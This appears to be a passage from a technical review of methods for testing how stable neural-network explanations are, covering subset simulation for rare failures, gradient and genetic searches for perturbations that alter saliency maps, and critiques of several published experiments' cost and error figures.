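A low explainability loss does not rule out stability failures. In the sensor example, the gradient at the seed implies that the output follows the first reading. Within 0.03 of the seed, this is wrong on only 1.4% of inputs, and never by more than 0.01. The explanation therefore describes its region well, even though the explainer gives the opposite scores at the corner.

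Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg exclude SHAP from their framework because a set of Shapley values does not specify a region or a classifier that should imitate the model there. This gap is significant because many financial firms use SHAP. A tester can still screen SHAP for stability or compare its scores with known answers. The sample-size formulas apply to both checks because she can judge each draw directly.

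## Estimating failures too rare for plain sampling

Suppose each reading of the two-sensor alarm can move by at most $r = 0.0251$. The explanation still flips only when the second reading gains more than 0.05 on the first, but the largest possible gain is now 0.0502. The failing inputs form a triangle with two sides of 0.0002, so

$$P_F = \frac{0.0002^2}{2 \times 0.0502^2} \approx 7.9 \times 10^{-6},$$

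or about 8 in a million. A tester using plain Monte Carlo would need 126,000 draws to expect a single failure, and 12.6 million to estimate the probability with a standard error of 10%.

Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure by splitting it into a series of events, each fairly likely given the previous one, and multiplying their conditional probabilities. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) illustrates this with coin flips. Getting $m$ heads in a row has probability $1/2^m$, but each head has probability $1/2$ given the ones before it. Engineers use the method to estimate how often structures fail. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapts it to misclassified inputs, and Huang and colleagues apply it to explanations.

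### How the search proceeds

The tester needs a score $s(x')$ that measures how close an input is to failing. For the alarm, she can use the second reading minus the first, $\delta_2 - \delta_1$. She draws $N$ inputs from $q$ and keeps the 10% with the highest scores. The lowest score among these becomes the first threshold. She then refills the sample to $N$ with new inputs above that threshold, keeps the top 10% again, and continues until the threshold reaches the point of failure.

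| Level | Gain must exceed | Share of inputs from the previous level | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0278 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.0431 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.0480 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.0495 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.04998 | 10% | 0.001% |
| 6 | 0.05 (failure) | 79% | 0.00079% |

Refilling the sample is difficult because few random draws exceed the higher thresholds. Let $E_i$ be the set of inputs above threshold $i$. Only one random draw in 100,000 lands in $E_5$, so drawing from $q$ until enough inputs qualify would take as much computation as plain sampling. The tester instead copies the surviving inputs at random until she has $N$ inputs again, then moves each copy with a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. At each step she proposes a small random change and accepts it if the new input is still in the ball and in $E_i$; otherwise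 the copy stays where it is. If $q$ is uniform and a proposed change is as likely as its reverse, enough of these steps spread the copies evenly over $E_i$.

For any other $q$, she should accept a qualifying move from $x'$ to $x''$ with probability $\min(1, q(x'')/q(x'))$. Huang and colleagues print the inverse of this ratio, but this doesn't affect their experiments because their $q$ is uniform.

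The estimate is the product of the shares $\hat{p}_i$ that survive each level. Its relative error $v$, the standard error divided by the probability itself, is roughly

$$v^2 \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1-\hat{p}_i}{\hat{p}_i N}\,(1 + \lambda_i),$$

where $m$ is the number of levels and $\lambda_i$ measures how much the Markov-chain samples depend on one another. For independent samples, $\lambda_i$ is zero. With 1,000 independent inputs per level, the alarm's failure probability would have a relative error of 21%.

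This works for the alarm only because we know which quantity leads to the flip. The discrepancy would be useless as $s$ because it is 0 outside the failing corner and 1 inside it, so there is no top 10% to keep. Webb and colleagues note that the method's theory assumes that $s$ has a continuous distribution. For a large network, nobody knows in advance what leads to a failure, so Huang and colleagues use the discrepancy as $s$. It probably changes more gradually there, because the explanation has thousands of scores, but a failure that occurs all at once would still be hard to find.

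### Different events for the two failure regions

In the failure region $F_1$, the prediction stays the same and the explanation changes. Small perturbations rarely change the predictions of a well-trained network, so Huang and colleagues can rank variants by discrepancy from the start. They use

$$s(x') = \begin{cases} \mathfrak{D}(g(x), g(x')) & \text{if the prediction stays the same,} \\ -\mathfrak{D}(g(x), g(x')) & \text{if it changes,} \end{cases}$$

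and raise the threshold until it reaches 2.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.4. The minus sign moves variants with a changed prediction to the bottom of the ranking.

Negative correlations cause problems here, as they did with the cut-offs, because a variant whose correlation falls from 0.1 to −0.1 drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Ranking variants by the correlation itself, lowest first, avoids this.

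In $F_2$ the prediction changes and the explanation stays the same. Misclassified variants are themselves rare, so an early sample may contain none whose explanations are worth comparing. Huang and colleagues therefore begin with a measure of how close the network is to changing its prediction:

$$J(x') = \max_{i \neq y} f_i(x') - f_y(x'),$$

where $y$ is the class predicted for the seed and $f_i$ is the model's output for class $i$. $J$ is negative as long as the prediction holds. The first thresholds raise it to zero, at which point every input in the sample is misclassified. The remaining thresholds raise the correlation with the seed's explanation until it exceeds 0.6.

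### What the reported sample counts leave out

Huang and colleagues tested three image networks: LeNet5 on handwritten digits (MNIST), ResNet20 on CIFAR10, and MobileNetV1 on photographs of faces (CelebA). The networks' accuracies on clean test images were 99.1%, 87.8% and 91.7%, respectively. They based the radii of the perturbation balls on how far apart the classes are. For MNIST, the main text gives a radius of 0.3 but an appendix gives 0.1, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to establish first which one was used. The searches kept 10% of inputs at each level and used 250 Markov steps per refill.

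They report how many samples subset simulation needed and how many plain Monte Carlo would need for the same relative error. For $F_1$ on MNIST, $\ln P_F$ was −12.25, a failure probability of 4.8 in a million. This requires five levels at 10% and a last one at 48%. The counts fit 2,500 inputs per level, and with independent samples the error formula gives

$$v^2 = \frac{5 \times 9 + 1.09}{2500} = 0.0184,$$

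which is the value they report. Six samples of 2,500 make 15,000. Plain Monte Carlo would need about $1/(P_F v^2)$, or 11.3 million draws, so subset simulation appears to be 750 times as efficient.

However, the 15,000 seems to leave out the Markov steps. Each of the five refills moves 2,500 inputs 250 times, and a tester normally has to explain a proposed input before she can accept it. The total is

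$$2500 + 5 \times 2500 \times 250 \approx 3.1 \text{ million explainer calls},$$

which reduces the advantage from 750 times to 3.6. The cost formula in Huang and colleagues' own appendix supports this count, since it multiplies the number of levels by the number of Markov steps and the sample size. The error formula also depends on those steps, because Huang and colleagues set $\lambda_i$ to zero on the assumption that many steps make the samples nearly independent. A tester cannot leave out the steps and keep the small error.

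The same recount for every row gives the following figures.

| Images and region | Failure probability | Samples reported | Calls including Markov steps | Plain Monte Carlo draws | Advantage after the recount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $F_1$ | $4.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 15,000 | 3.1 million | $1.13 \times 10^{7}$ | 3.6 |
| MNIST, $F_2$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-11}$ | 27,500 | 6.3 million | $1.34 \times 10^{12}$ | 210,000 |
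| CIFAR10, $F_1$ | 0.45 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1 |
| CIFAR10, $F_2$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-15}$ | 40,000 | 9.4 million | $7.22 \times 10^{15}$ | 770 million |
| CelebA, $F_1$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-14}$ | 35,000 | 8.1 million | $9.29 \times 10^{14}$ | 110 million |
| CelebA, $F_2$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-31}$ | 80,000 | 19.4 million | $4.68 \times 10^{31}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ |

Subset simulation still has an enormous advantage when failures are very rare. Huang and colleagues state that it needed fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo in all six cases, but the two methods tied on the $F_1$ failures on CIFAR10, which were so common that the first random sample was enough. With 250 steps per refill, subset simulation needs fewer calls than plain Monte Carlo only when failures are rarer than about one in 40,000. A tester can find out whether she needs it by running a small plain sample first.

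The recount gives an upper limit for $F_2$ because the early levels use $J$, which requires running the model but not the explainer. On the standard MNIST network, averaged over 100 seeds, $\ln P$ was −24.28 for misclassification and −31.47 for $F_2$. About ten of the fourteen levels could therefore run without computing explanations, which would save little time with an input gradient but a great deal with LIME.

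The running times that Webb and colleagues report for misclassification, which include the Markov steps, also suggest that subset simulation has a modest advantage when failures are not extremely rare. On a two-million-parameter image network, subset simulation took between 5 and 15 minutes per estimate, and plain Monte Carlo with five million draws took about an hour. On a small network that predicts car collisions, subset simulation took about 3 seconds and plain Monte Carlo about 3 minutes. These ratios are only a rough guide because Webb and colleagues did not compare the two methods at equal error.

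Shorter chains would require fewer calls. The original form of subset simulation starts one chain from each survivor and keeps every step as a sample. With 2,500 inputs per level, the MNIST search would then take about 14,000 calls. The samples would be more dependent, but even if $\lambda_i$ were 3, using four times as many inputs would compensate, for a total of about 55,000 calls. Short chains may stay close to the inputs they started from, which can bias the estimate as well as increase its variance.

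Even one search can be impractical with a slow explainer. Huang and colleagues explained 1,000 MNIST images on an Nvidia A100 graphics card in 0.02 seconds with input × gradient and 99 seconds with LIME. At those speeds, the 3.1 million calls for a single seed would take about a minute with input × gradient and 3.6 days with LIME. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) describes the standard method as "not applicable" when each evaluation takes a lot of computation, and proposes a version that plans its evaluations with techniques from the design of computer experiments.

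The averages in the table can also mislead. Each result is an average over ten seeds, apparently of the logarithm of the failure probability. If explanations fail on 1% of one seed's variants and on a fraction $10^{-30}$ of another's, the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of $10^{-16}$, although 0.5% of all the variants fail. A tester who wants the overall failure rate would need to average the probabilities themselves.

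### How far plain sampling can confirm the estimates

Huang and colleagues checked the accuracy of subset simulation by comparing it with $10^8$ plain Monte Carlo draws on variants of one MNIST seed, explained with input × gradient. They varied how rare failures were by moving the cut-off for the correlation, and the two sets of estimates overlapped. When 2% of variants failed, 100 Markov steps were enough for a precise estimate, but rarer failures needed more steps. In a similar check on CIFAR10, each plain Monte Carlo estimate took 154 minutes.

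According to Huang and colleagues, $10^8$ draws can accurately estimate a failure probability $P_F$ when $\ln P_F$ is around −17 to −18. That seems generous, because the expected number of failures is about four at −17, which gives a relative error of about 50%, and only one or two at −18. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures, which $10^8$ draws provide only when $\ln P_F$ is above about −13.8. Four of the six estimates in the table are far below that, and no comparable plain-sampling check confirms them.

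Webb and colleagues have some evidence from rarer events. Other researchers had used formal verification to establish which of 500 safety properties the collision network could violate. Subset simulation found violations of all 172 properties that could be violated and of none of the other 328. Plain Monte Carlo missed eight of the rarest violations even with $10^{10}$ draws. Subset simulation can therefore find failures that plain sampling misses, but these results do not confirm its estimates of their probabilities. The network also has only six inputs, compared with 12,288 for a CelebA photograph.

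A tester could check the estimates on a model whose failure probability she can calculate, such as a version of the alarm with hundreds of sensors. If the estimates are wrong there, she has little reason to trust a figure like $10^{-31}$ for a face classifier.

If no failure exists, the thresholds could keep rising forever without reaching the cut-off, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and then report zero. Huang and colleagues set this minimum at $\ln P = -100$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, and several of their results equal −100. In these cases the estimate fell below the minimum, but the true probability could be higher because the search may have missed failures.

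### Bias and slow mixing

Subset simulation gives the right answer on average if the thresholds are fixed in advance and the sample at every level is independent. In practice, the survivors of one level become the starting points for the next, so an unrepresentative sample can affect every later level. Huang and colleagues show that the relative bias shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Ignoring smaller terms, this bias is at most the sum of $v_i v_j$ over all pairs of levels, where $v_i$ is the relative error of level $i$ alone.

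With 2,500 inputs per level, this bound is about 4% for $F_1$ on MNIST and 160% for $F_2$ on CelebA. Even at 160%, the expected estimate would be 2.6 times too high, which would change $\ln P_F$ by only about 1, from a value near −71. Both bounds assume that the Markov chains eventually explore each level fully.

The errors at different levels may also be positively correlated. If the correlation were perfect, $v^2$ for $F_1$ on MNIST would rise from 0.018 to 0.10. Plain Monte Carlo could match that accuracy with about two million draws, fewer than the 3.1 million calls in the recount.

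Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, warns that bias could accumulate over the levels and criticises the usual arguments for ignoring it. He ran the method 500 times on a textbook example and found that the estimates were strongly skewed, but their logarithms were close to normally distributed. A tester should therefore calculate intervals for $\ln P_F$. If the estimate of $\ln P_F$ is −12.25 and the relative error of $P_F$ is 13.6%, the 95% interval runs from −12.52 to −11.98, or from 3.7 to 6.3 failures per million. This interval accounts for sampling error but not bias.

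#### Why chains move slowly through images

A chain mixes well if it soon reaches inputs that depend little on its starting point. This is hard with many features. Suppose a tester changes all 1,024 pixels of an MNIST image (enlarged to 32 × 32) at every step and rejects any move that takes a pixel outside the ball. Huang and colleagues recommend adjusting the step size so that about 23% of moves are accepted. That limits each pixel to moving by at most about 0.6% of the radius per step. After 250 steps, a typical pixel will be about 2.5% of the radius from its starting value. Most of the refilled sample would then be near-copies of the survivors, and $\lambda_i$ would be well above zero.

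*Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) also reports that the original Metropolis algorithm, which changes all features together, produces highly correlated samples in high dimensions. A modified sampler accepts or rejects each feature's change separately, so a pixel that would leave the ball keeps its old value while the others move. *Subset sampling method*, a guide to the statistical software package OpenTURNS, recommends this modification for inputs with many features. The tester still has to check that the complete input stays above the threshold, and reject the whole move if it doesn't.

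The number of steps needed also grows with the size of the input. In Webb and colleagues' tests of misclassification, 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy on MNIST and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR10, with about four times as many features, needed more steps for similar accuracy. Huang and colleagues used 250 steps for both CIFAR10 and CelebA, which has four times as many features as CIFAR10. Their CelebA results are therefore the most doubtful, although explanations may need a different number of steps from predictions. A tester can double the number of steps and see whether the estimate changes.

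### Missing a separate failure region

Even with many steps, a search can find one type of failure and miss another. Breitung devised an example with two independent standard normal variables, in which the system fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. About 99% of failures come from the first variable, because a value above 4 is roughly 110 times as likely as one above 5. But near the centre of the distribution, raising the second variable brings the system towards failure much faster. The early thresholds therefore keep samples with a high second value and discard most of those that would lead to the more common type of failure.

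*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) ran subset simulation 10,000 times on this example with 500 samples per level. The average estimate was $3.23 \times 10^{-5}$, close to the reference value of $3.19 \times 10^{-5}$, but the typical error of a single run was a factor of 78. These figures would be consistent with about five in six runs finding only the smaller region and the rest overestimating the probability about sixfold. In that case, five runs would have a 40% chance of all giving the same wrong answer. Agreement between a few runs is therefore weak evidence that the search has found all the important failures. Using 4,000 samples per level reduced the typical error to a factor of 5.

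Explanations could fail in a similar way. Darkening an image might change its explanation gradually but rarely reach the cut-off, while an unusual pattern of pixels might leave the explanation almost unchanged until it suddenly flips. The first few levels would favour darker images, and the search might never reach the pattern.

Kanjilal and Bect's remedy divides the input space into sectors around the centre and gives each its own thresholds, so that no sector empties early. With two sectors that separated the failure regions, the typical error fell to a factor of about 3, with slightly more evaluations. When the dividing line left both routes to failure largely in the same sector, the error was as large as before. Choosing sectors is easy in two dimensions, where the regions are visible, but much harder with thousands of pixels. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022)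 proposes another modification for searches that fail to explore the whole space. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines the levels with importance sampling, which draws more inputs from likely failure regions and corrects for this with weights. Huang and colleagues avoided importance sampling because it may not work with high-dimensional inputs.

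For moderately rare failures, plain Monte Carlo is a useful check on subset simulation because it has no early thresholds that could favour one region. In Breitung's example, 94,000 plain draws have a 95% chance of including a failure, which would almost certainly come from the region that subset simulation tends to miss.

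## Optimising an input until its explanation fails

Subset simulation uses most of its explainer calls to keep each sample spread over the inputs above a threshold, because the probability estimate depends on that spread. A tester who wants only the worst failure can skip this work and push an input towards failure directly. She looks for the largest discrepancy among inputs that differ from the seed by at most $r$ in each feature and keep its predicted class. For the two-sensor alarm, she can easily see that she should lower the first reading and raise the second as far as $r$ allows. For a photograph, she has to work out whether to raise or lower each of thousands of pixel values without changing the predicted class.

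### Following the slope of the discrepancy

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou introduced this problem for neural networks in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) and solved it with gradients. They take the absolute value of each score and divide by the total, so only the relative scores $s_i(x)$ matter. Their search then increases one of three quantities. The top-$k$ attack uses $-\sum_{i \in B} s_i(x')$, where $B$ contains the $k$ highest-scoring pixels of the seed, to reduce those pixels' share of the total score. The mass-centre attack moves the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible. The targeted attack increases the total score inside a region the attacker chooses.

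Each iteration changes every pixel by the same small amount $\alpha$, up or down, depending on which increases the chosen quantity $D$:

$$x^{p} = x^{p-1} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x^{p-1})\big).$$

If a pixel leaves the ball, the algorithm moves it back to the edge. Ghorbani and colleagues ran 300 iterations with $\alpha = 0.5$. With a radius of 8, a pixel can reach the edge in 16 steps, so there are many iterations left in which its direction can change.

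The algorithm does not check whether the predicted class has changed until it has taken all its steps. It then discards every iterate with a different class and returns the remaining one with the largest $D$. If the path soon crosses into another class and stays there, most of the iterations are wasted. This may be uncommon in practice. For 1,000 CIFAR10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that changes the explanation fastest and the direction that changes the prediction fastest, and describe the two as orthogonal.

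#### How much random perturbations achieve

They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, using a small network, SqueezeNet. As a baseline, they randomly added or subtracted the full radius at every pixel. At a radius of 8, this random change left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000 for each of the three explainers, so much of the instability did not require optimisation.

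The top-$k$ and mass-centre attacks lowered this overlap much further, without changing the predicted class or greatly changing the network's confidence. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three to attack. In one targeted example, the network correctly classified a trailer truck before and after the attack, but the explanation moved to a cloud above it.

The overlap figure overstates the damage done by the random perturbations, which changed small patches of the heatmaps but left the overall shape largely intact. According to Ghorbani and colleagues, the distance the heatmap's centre of mass moved best matched the change a viewer perceives, and by that measure the mass-centre attack did the most damage. The comparison also favours the attacks because each attack returns the best of 300 iterates, while the baseline is a single random perturbation. A tester repeating the experiment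 could draw 300 random perturbations per image and keep the most damaging one.

A short calculation helps explain why optimisation beats chance by so much. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the gradient changes by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the model's second derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues take the simple model $S = h(w^{\top}x)$, a weighted sum followed by a curve $h$. The relative change in each feature's score is

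$$\frac{h''(w^{\top}x)}{h'(w^{\top}x)}\; w^{\top}\delta.$$

Choosing $\delta = r\,\text{sign}(w)$ makes $w^{\top}\delta$ as large as possible. If the $d$ weights are equal in size and their squares sum to 1, the maximum is $r\sqrt{d}$, whereas random signs typically give about $r$. The optimised perturbation is then 55 times as effective as random signs for a CIFAR10 image and 388 times as effective for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. This fits their finding that explanations of CIFAR10 images were harder to change than those of ImageNet photographs.

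However, the model is too simple to show an actual failure. Every score changes by the same factor, so the relative scores stay the same. The same perturbation also changes the prediction faster than any other. An attack that reorders the scores without changing the predicted class needs a network that responds to several different combinations of features.

### Why the search needs second derivatives

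The input gradient is a first derivative of the model, so the search needs a second derivative to predict how the gradient will change when a pixel changes. Networks built from ReLU and max-pooling are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

In the alarm example, the explanation at the seed (1.00, 0.95) is (1, 0), and it stays (1, 0) if either reading changes slightly. The discrepancy therefore has zero gradient there, and a gradient search never leaves the seed.

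Replacing the maximum with a smooth approximation, the log-sum-exp function, gives the search a direction:

$$f_\beta(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(e^{\beta x_1} + e^{\beta x_2}\big).$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the closer $f_\beta$ comes to the maximum. Its gradient is $(p, 1-p)$, with

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(x_1 - x_2)}}.$$

With $\beta = 50$, the explanation at the seed is (0.92, 0.08). Suppose the search tries to reduce $p$, as the top-$k$ attack would with $k = 1$. The derivative of $p$ is $\beta p(1-p) = 3.5$ with respect to the first reading and −3.5 with respect to the second, so the search lowers the first and raises the second. With a step of 0.01 and a radius of 0.0251, it goes through

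$$(0.99, 0.96) \;\to\; (0.98, 0.97) \;\to\; (0.9749, 0.9751).$$

At the last point, the original model's gradient is (0, 1). Reaching this failure took three optimisation steps, whereas finding one by plain Monte Carlo would take 126,000 draws on average.

If the objective is the squared difference from the seed's explanation, its slope at the seed is zero even for a smooth model, because the difference is at its minimum there. A gradient search on this objective therefore has to start from a slightly perturbed copy of the seed.

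Ghorbani and colleagues apply the same remedy to whole networks. When they calculate each step, they replace ReLU with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$, which is the log-sum-exp of $z$ and 0. They report that the resulting images also work against the original ReLU network.

#### What smoothing loses

The discrepancy on the smoothed model can be higher or lower than on the original. With a radius of 0.02, the alarm's worst corner is (0.98, 0.97). The smoothed explanation there is (0.62, 0.38), a mean squared difference of 0.09 from the seed, but the original explanation has not changed. With a radius of 0.03, the smoothed discrepancy reaches 0.30 and the original reaches 1. A tester should therefore use the smoothed model only to choose steps, and calculate the discrepancy and the predicted class on the original. Even then, the worst input for the smoothed model may not be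 the worst for the original.

She also has to choose how much to smooth. With $\beta = 1{,}000$ the alarm's approximation is excellent, but the slope at the seed is about $2 \times 10^{-19}$, which rounding errors could easily swamp in a larger model. Smoothing too much changes what the model does. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, replaced ReLU with a smoother function in a trained ResNet50. Its explanations became almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, fell from 77% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. Someone who ran both the attack and the measurement on such a model would conclude that the explainer was excellent, even though the model could no longer classify the photographs.

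Mehrpanah and colleagues keep the original network, including its ReLUs, and explain a different output. They differentiate the log-probability $z_i - \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$ instead of the raw class score $z_i$, because the log-probability is curved even where every $z_j$ is linear. However, the search then tests an explainer of log-probabilities, and its results may not hold for one that explains raw scores. The extra curvature also fades as the network becomes confident. With two classes, it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ here is the probability of the predicted class, so it is about 25 times smaller at 99% confidence than at 50%. The extra curvature also gives no information about how close the input is to the next ReLU boundary, where the raw scores' gradients would jump.

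### Steering an explanation towards a chosen picture

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), by Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues, showed that a barely visible perturbation can turn an explanation into an arbitrary target map, rather than just disturb the heatmap. The perturbation leaves all the class probabilities approximately the same, which is stricter than preserving only the predicted class.

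One way to set up such a search is to minimise

$$\lVert g(x') - t \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $t$ is the target explanation and $\gamma$ determines how heavily changes in the output count. For someone testing for tampering, success is more worrying than a large discrepancy. A scrambled heatmap might make a radiologist suspicious, but one that neatly highlights the wrong organ might not.

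Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect through curvature. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If an attacker moves the input along the surface, the output stays the same, but the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. They prove that the change in a gradient-based explanation is at most proportional to the surface's curvature and to the distance travelled along it.

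For the alarm, the surface is a curve in two dimensions. All the readings whose maximum is 1.00 form a right-angled corner, and moving around the corner turns the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Log-sum-exp rounds off the corner, giving a bend whose radius at its tightest point is $\sqrt{2}/\beta$, or 0.028 when $\beta = 50$. Halving $\beta$ doubles this radius, so near that point the same small movement turns the gradient about half as far. The exact maximum has an infinitely sharp corner, so its curvature has no finite bound. An attacker needs smoothing to find a search direction, and a developer can also use it to limit how far the explanation can turn.

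### Searching without gradients

LIME and SHAP are poorly suited to gradient search. LIME's scores vary with its random samples, and in an image, a tiny change to one pixel can alter the groups of pixels that LIME scores. A tester may also lack access to the model's internals. Huang and colleagues therefore use a genetic algorithm, which needs only the explanation and the prediction for each candidate input.

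The genetic algorithm starts with a population of 1,000 random variants of the seed, all inside the perturbation ball. Each variant's fitness is its discrepancy, with a minus sign if the prediction changes, which is the same score that ranked variants in subset simulation. The algorithm picks parents with probability proportional to their fitness. Crossover swaps half of the pixels between two parents to make two children, and mutation randomly alters some of the children's pixels while keeping the children inside the ball. Parents and children go on to the next round. The search can stop when the best fitness no longer improves, but Huang and colleagues fix the number of rounds at 500 for simplicity.

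To find wrong predictions with preserved explanations, they again push the network towards a misclassification first. Once more than half of the population is misclassified, they start rewarding explanations that resemble the seed's.

Selection in proportion to fitness doesn't work with negative values, because a variant with a changed prediction would have a negative probability of becoming a parent. A working program has to shift the fitness values or set the negative ones to zero. The reciprocal of the correlation is also unsuitable when the correlation is negative. For example, a variant with a different class and a correlation of −0.1 gets a fitness of 10. Using one minus the correlation as the discrepancy would fix this and let the search continue towards opposite explanations instead of stopping at unrelated ones.

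The reciprocal also affects how quickly the search starts to improve. When correlations in the population range from 0.8 to 0.9, the best variant is only 12.5% more likely to become a parent than the worst, so early selection is nearly random. When they range from 0.1 to 0.2, the best is twice as likely as the worst.

A search with a population of 1,000 over 500 rounds calls the explainer 500,000 times per seed, while the gradient attack computes 300 explanations and their derivatives. On a photograph of a face, Huang and colleagues found that the discrepancy levelled off after about 300 rounds and that populations above 500 brought no significant improvement, so 150,000 calls might have been enough for that seed. Reducing the number of calls matters when the explainer is slow. At the speeds they measured, the full search on one MNIST digit takes about 10 seconds with input × gradient and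 14 hours with LIME.

Like subset simulation, the algorithm needs a discrepancy that rises gradually. On the alarm with a radius of 0.0251, an initial population of 1,000 has a 0.8% chance of containing a failure. Until one appears, every variant has the same fitness and the algorithm is no better than random sampling.

### Whether recent searches hold the prediction fixed

If the prediction changes, a different explanation may be correct. Three recent papers handle this quite differently. Mehrpanah and colleagues compare ways of training networks whose explanations are stable. *Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) and *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) test security classifiers, such as detectors of phishing websites.

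| Search | What it tries to achieve | How it treats the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mehrpanah and colleagues | The largest angle between two explanations | Small penalty for changes in the log-probabilities |
| Mia and Pritom, genetic attack | A different order of SHAP scores | No term for the prediction in the loss |
| Mia and Pritom, black-box attack | An explanation close to a chosen target | Counts a success only if the class stays the same |
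| Rajhans and Khawarev | Misclassification | Tries to change it |

Mehrpanah and colleagues scale both explanations to length 1 and maximise the distance between them minus $\gamma$ times the change in the log-probabilities. The distance is $2\sin(a/2)$, where $a$ is the angle between the explanations, so it ranges from 0 to 2. With $\gamma = 0.0001$, the penalty is almost negligible. If a two-class prediction flips from 60:40 to 40:60, the log-probabilities change by 0.57, which gives a penalty of 0.00006. The search can change the class whenever that helps to rotate the explanation, so the result mixes stability failures with changes in the explanation that the new prediction may justify.

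By this measure, training ResNet50 with a high learning rate lowered the average distance from 0.61 to 0.10. If we ignore the tiny penalty, those distances correspond to angles of about 35 and 6 degrees. The test takes a lot of computation because an evaluator has to differentiate each explanation, but the search takes only ten steps per input. The fourfold increase in computation that Mehrpanah and colleagues report comes from training a network with an explicit penalty on its sensitivity to the input, not from this test. Raising the learning rate adds almost no computation.

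Mia and Pritom test six attacks. Four alter the model, its outputs or the background data that SHAP uses for comparison. The other two alter the explained input, and neither changed the explanations much. The genetic attack ran for up to 500 iterations on linear and tree models and up to 20 on neural networks. In their example, a logistic regression that detects malware, the rank correlation between the SHAP scores before and after the attack was 0.92. In the other cases it was between 0.95 and 1.

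The weak result is unsurprising for logistic regression. If the features are treated as independent, a feature's SHAP score in a linear model is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Small changes in the values therefore change the scores only slightly, and can reorder only features whose scores were already close. For the neural networks, 20 iterations may have been too few.

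The black-box attack failed on every sample from three of the four datasets and succeeded on 4 of 50 samples (8%) from the fourth. It took 1.87 hours for 50 samples on the smallest dataset and 22 hours on the malware data. The paper that introduced the attack reported success rates of at least 97.5% but came without code, so Mia and Pritom wrote their own version. Their results could reflect differences between the two programs as well as the stability of the explanations.

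Rajhans and Khawarev attack the predictions of neural networks and tree models, then measure how far the SHAP scores move. Most of their attacks change many predictions, so the movement in the scores is little evidence of stability failures. One exception is an attack on XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. On the phishing data, average accuracy was 98.0% under this attack and 98.1% on clean inputs, so nearly all the predictions must have stayed the same.

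Rajhans and Khawarev summarise the effect on explanations with an index from 0 to 1 and report values of 0.06 to 0.16 for XGBoost. The index divides the movement of the attribution scores at each perturbation size by their movement at the largest size. If the movement grows steadily, the index is 0.5 however far the scores move. A value of 0.06 means the scores had moved about as far at the smallest perturbation tested as at the largest. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that the index measures only the shape of this curve. It therefore cannot support their statement that the attribution drift was "substantial", which depends on the size of the movement.

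### How a search can mislead

A search always returns the largest discrepancy it found, but it may have stopped at a local optimum, an input where every small change reduces the discrepancy although a worse failure exists elsewhere in the ball. The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues always starts at the seed, so with a deterministic explainer it returns the same answer every time, and repeating it cannot show whether a worse failure exists. Starting from different random points in the ball is more informative. If the runs end at very different discrepancies, there are several local optima and probably others that no run has reached.

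The number of restarts needed depends on what fraction of starting points lead to the worst failure. If one in ten does, ten restarts miss it 35% of the time, and a tester needs 29 for a 95% chance of finding it. Huang and colleagues instead rely on a diverse initial population, which helps, but crossover gradually makes the variants more alike. The search could therefore still have levelled off at a local optimum after 300 rounds. Running the algorithm again with a new population would help check this.

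Two checks can show that a search has missed the true maximum. The worst-case discrepancy cannot fall as the radius grows, because a larger ball contains every input in a smaller one. A random draw from the same ball also cannot exceed the worst case. Both checks take little compute if the explainer is fast, and if either fails, the search needs more steps or more starts.

A weak attack that beats a stronger one is another warning sign. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked a neural network with a single large step and with ten smaller ones, which normally do more damage. On the phishing data, average accuracy was 61% under the single step and 73% under the ten. They attribute this to the step size. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, while the single step could use the whole radius, up to 0.3. Mehrpanah and colleagues also use ten steps of 0.01, with a radius of 1. If they measure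 the steps and the radius in the same way, their search can move at most a tenth of the radius. They say the trends hold under other settings, although the absolute values may change.

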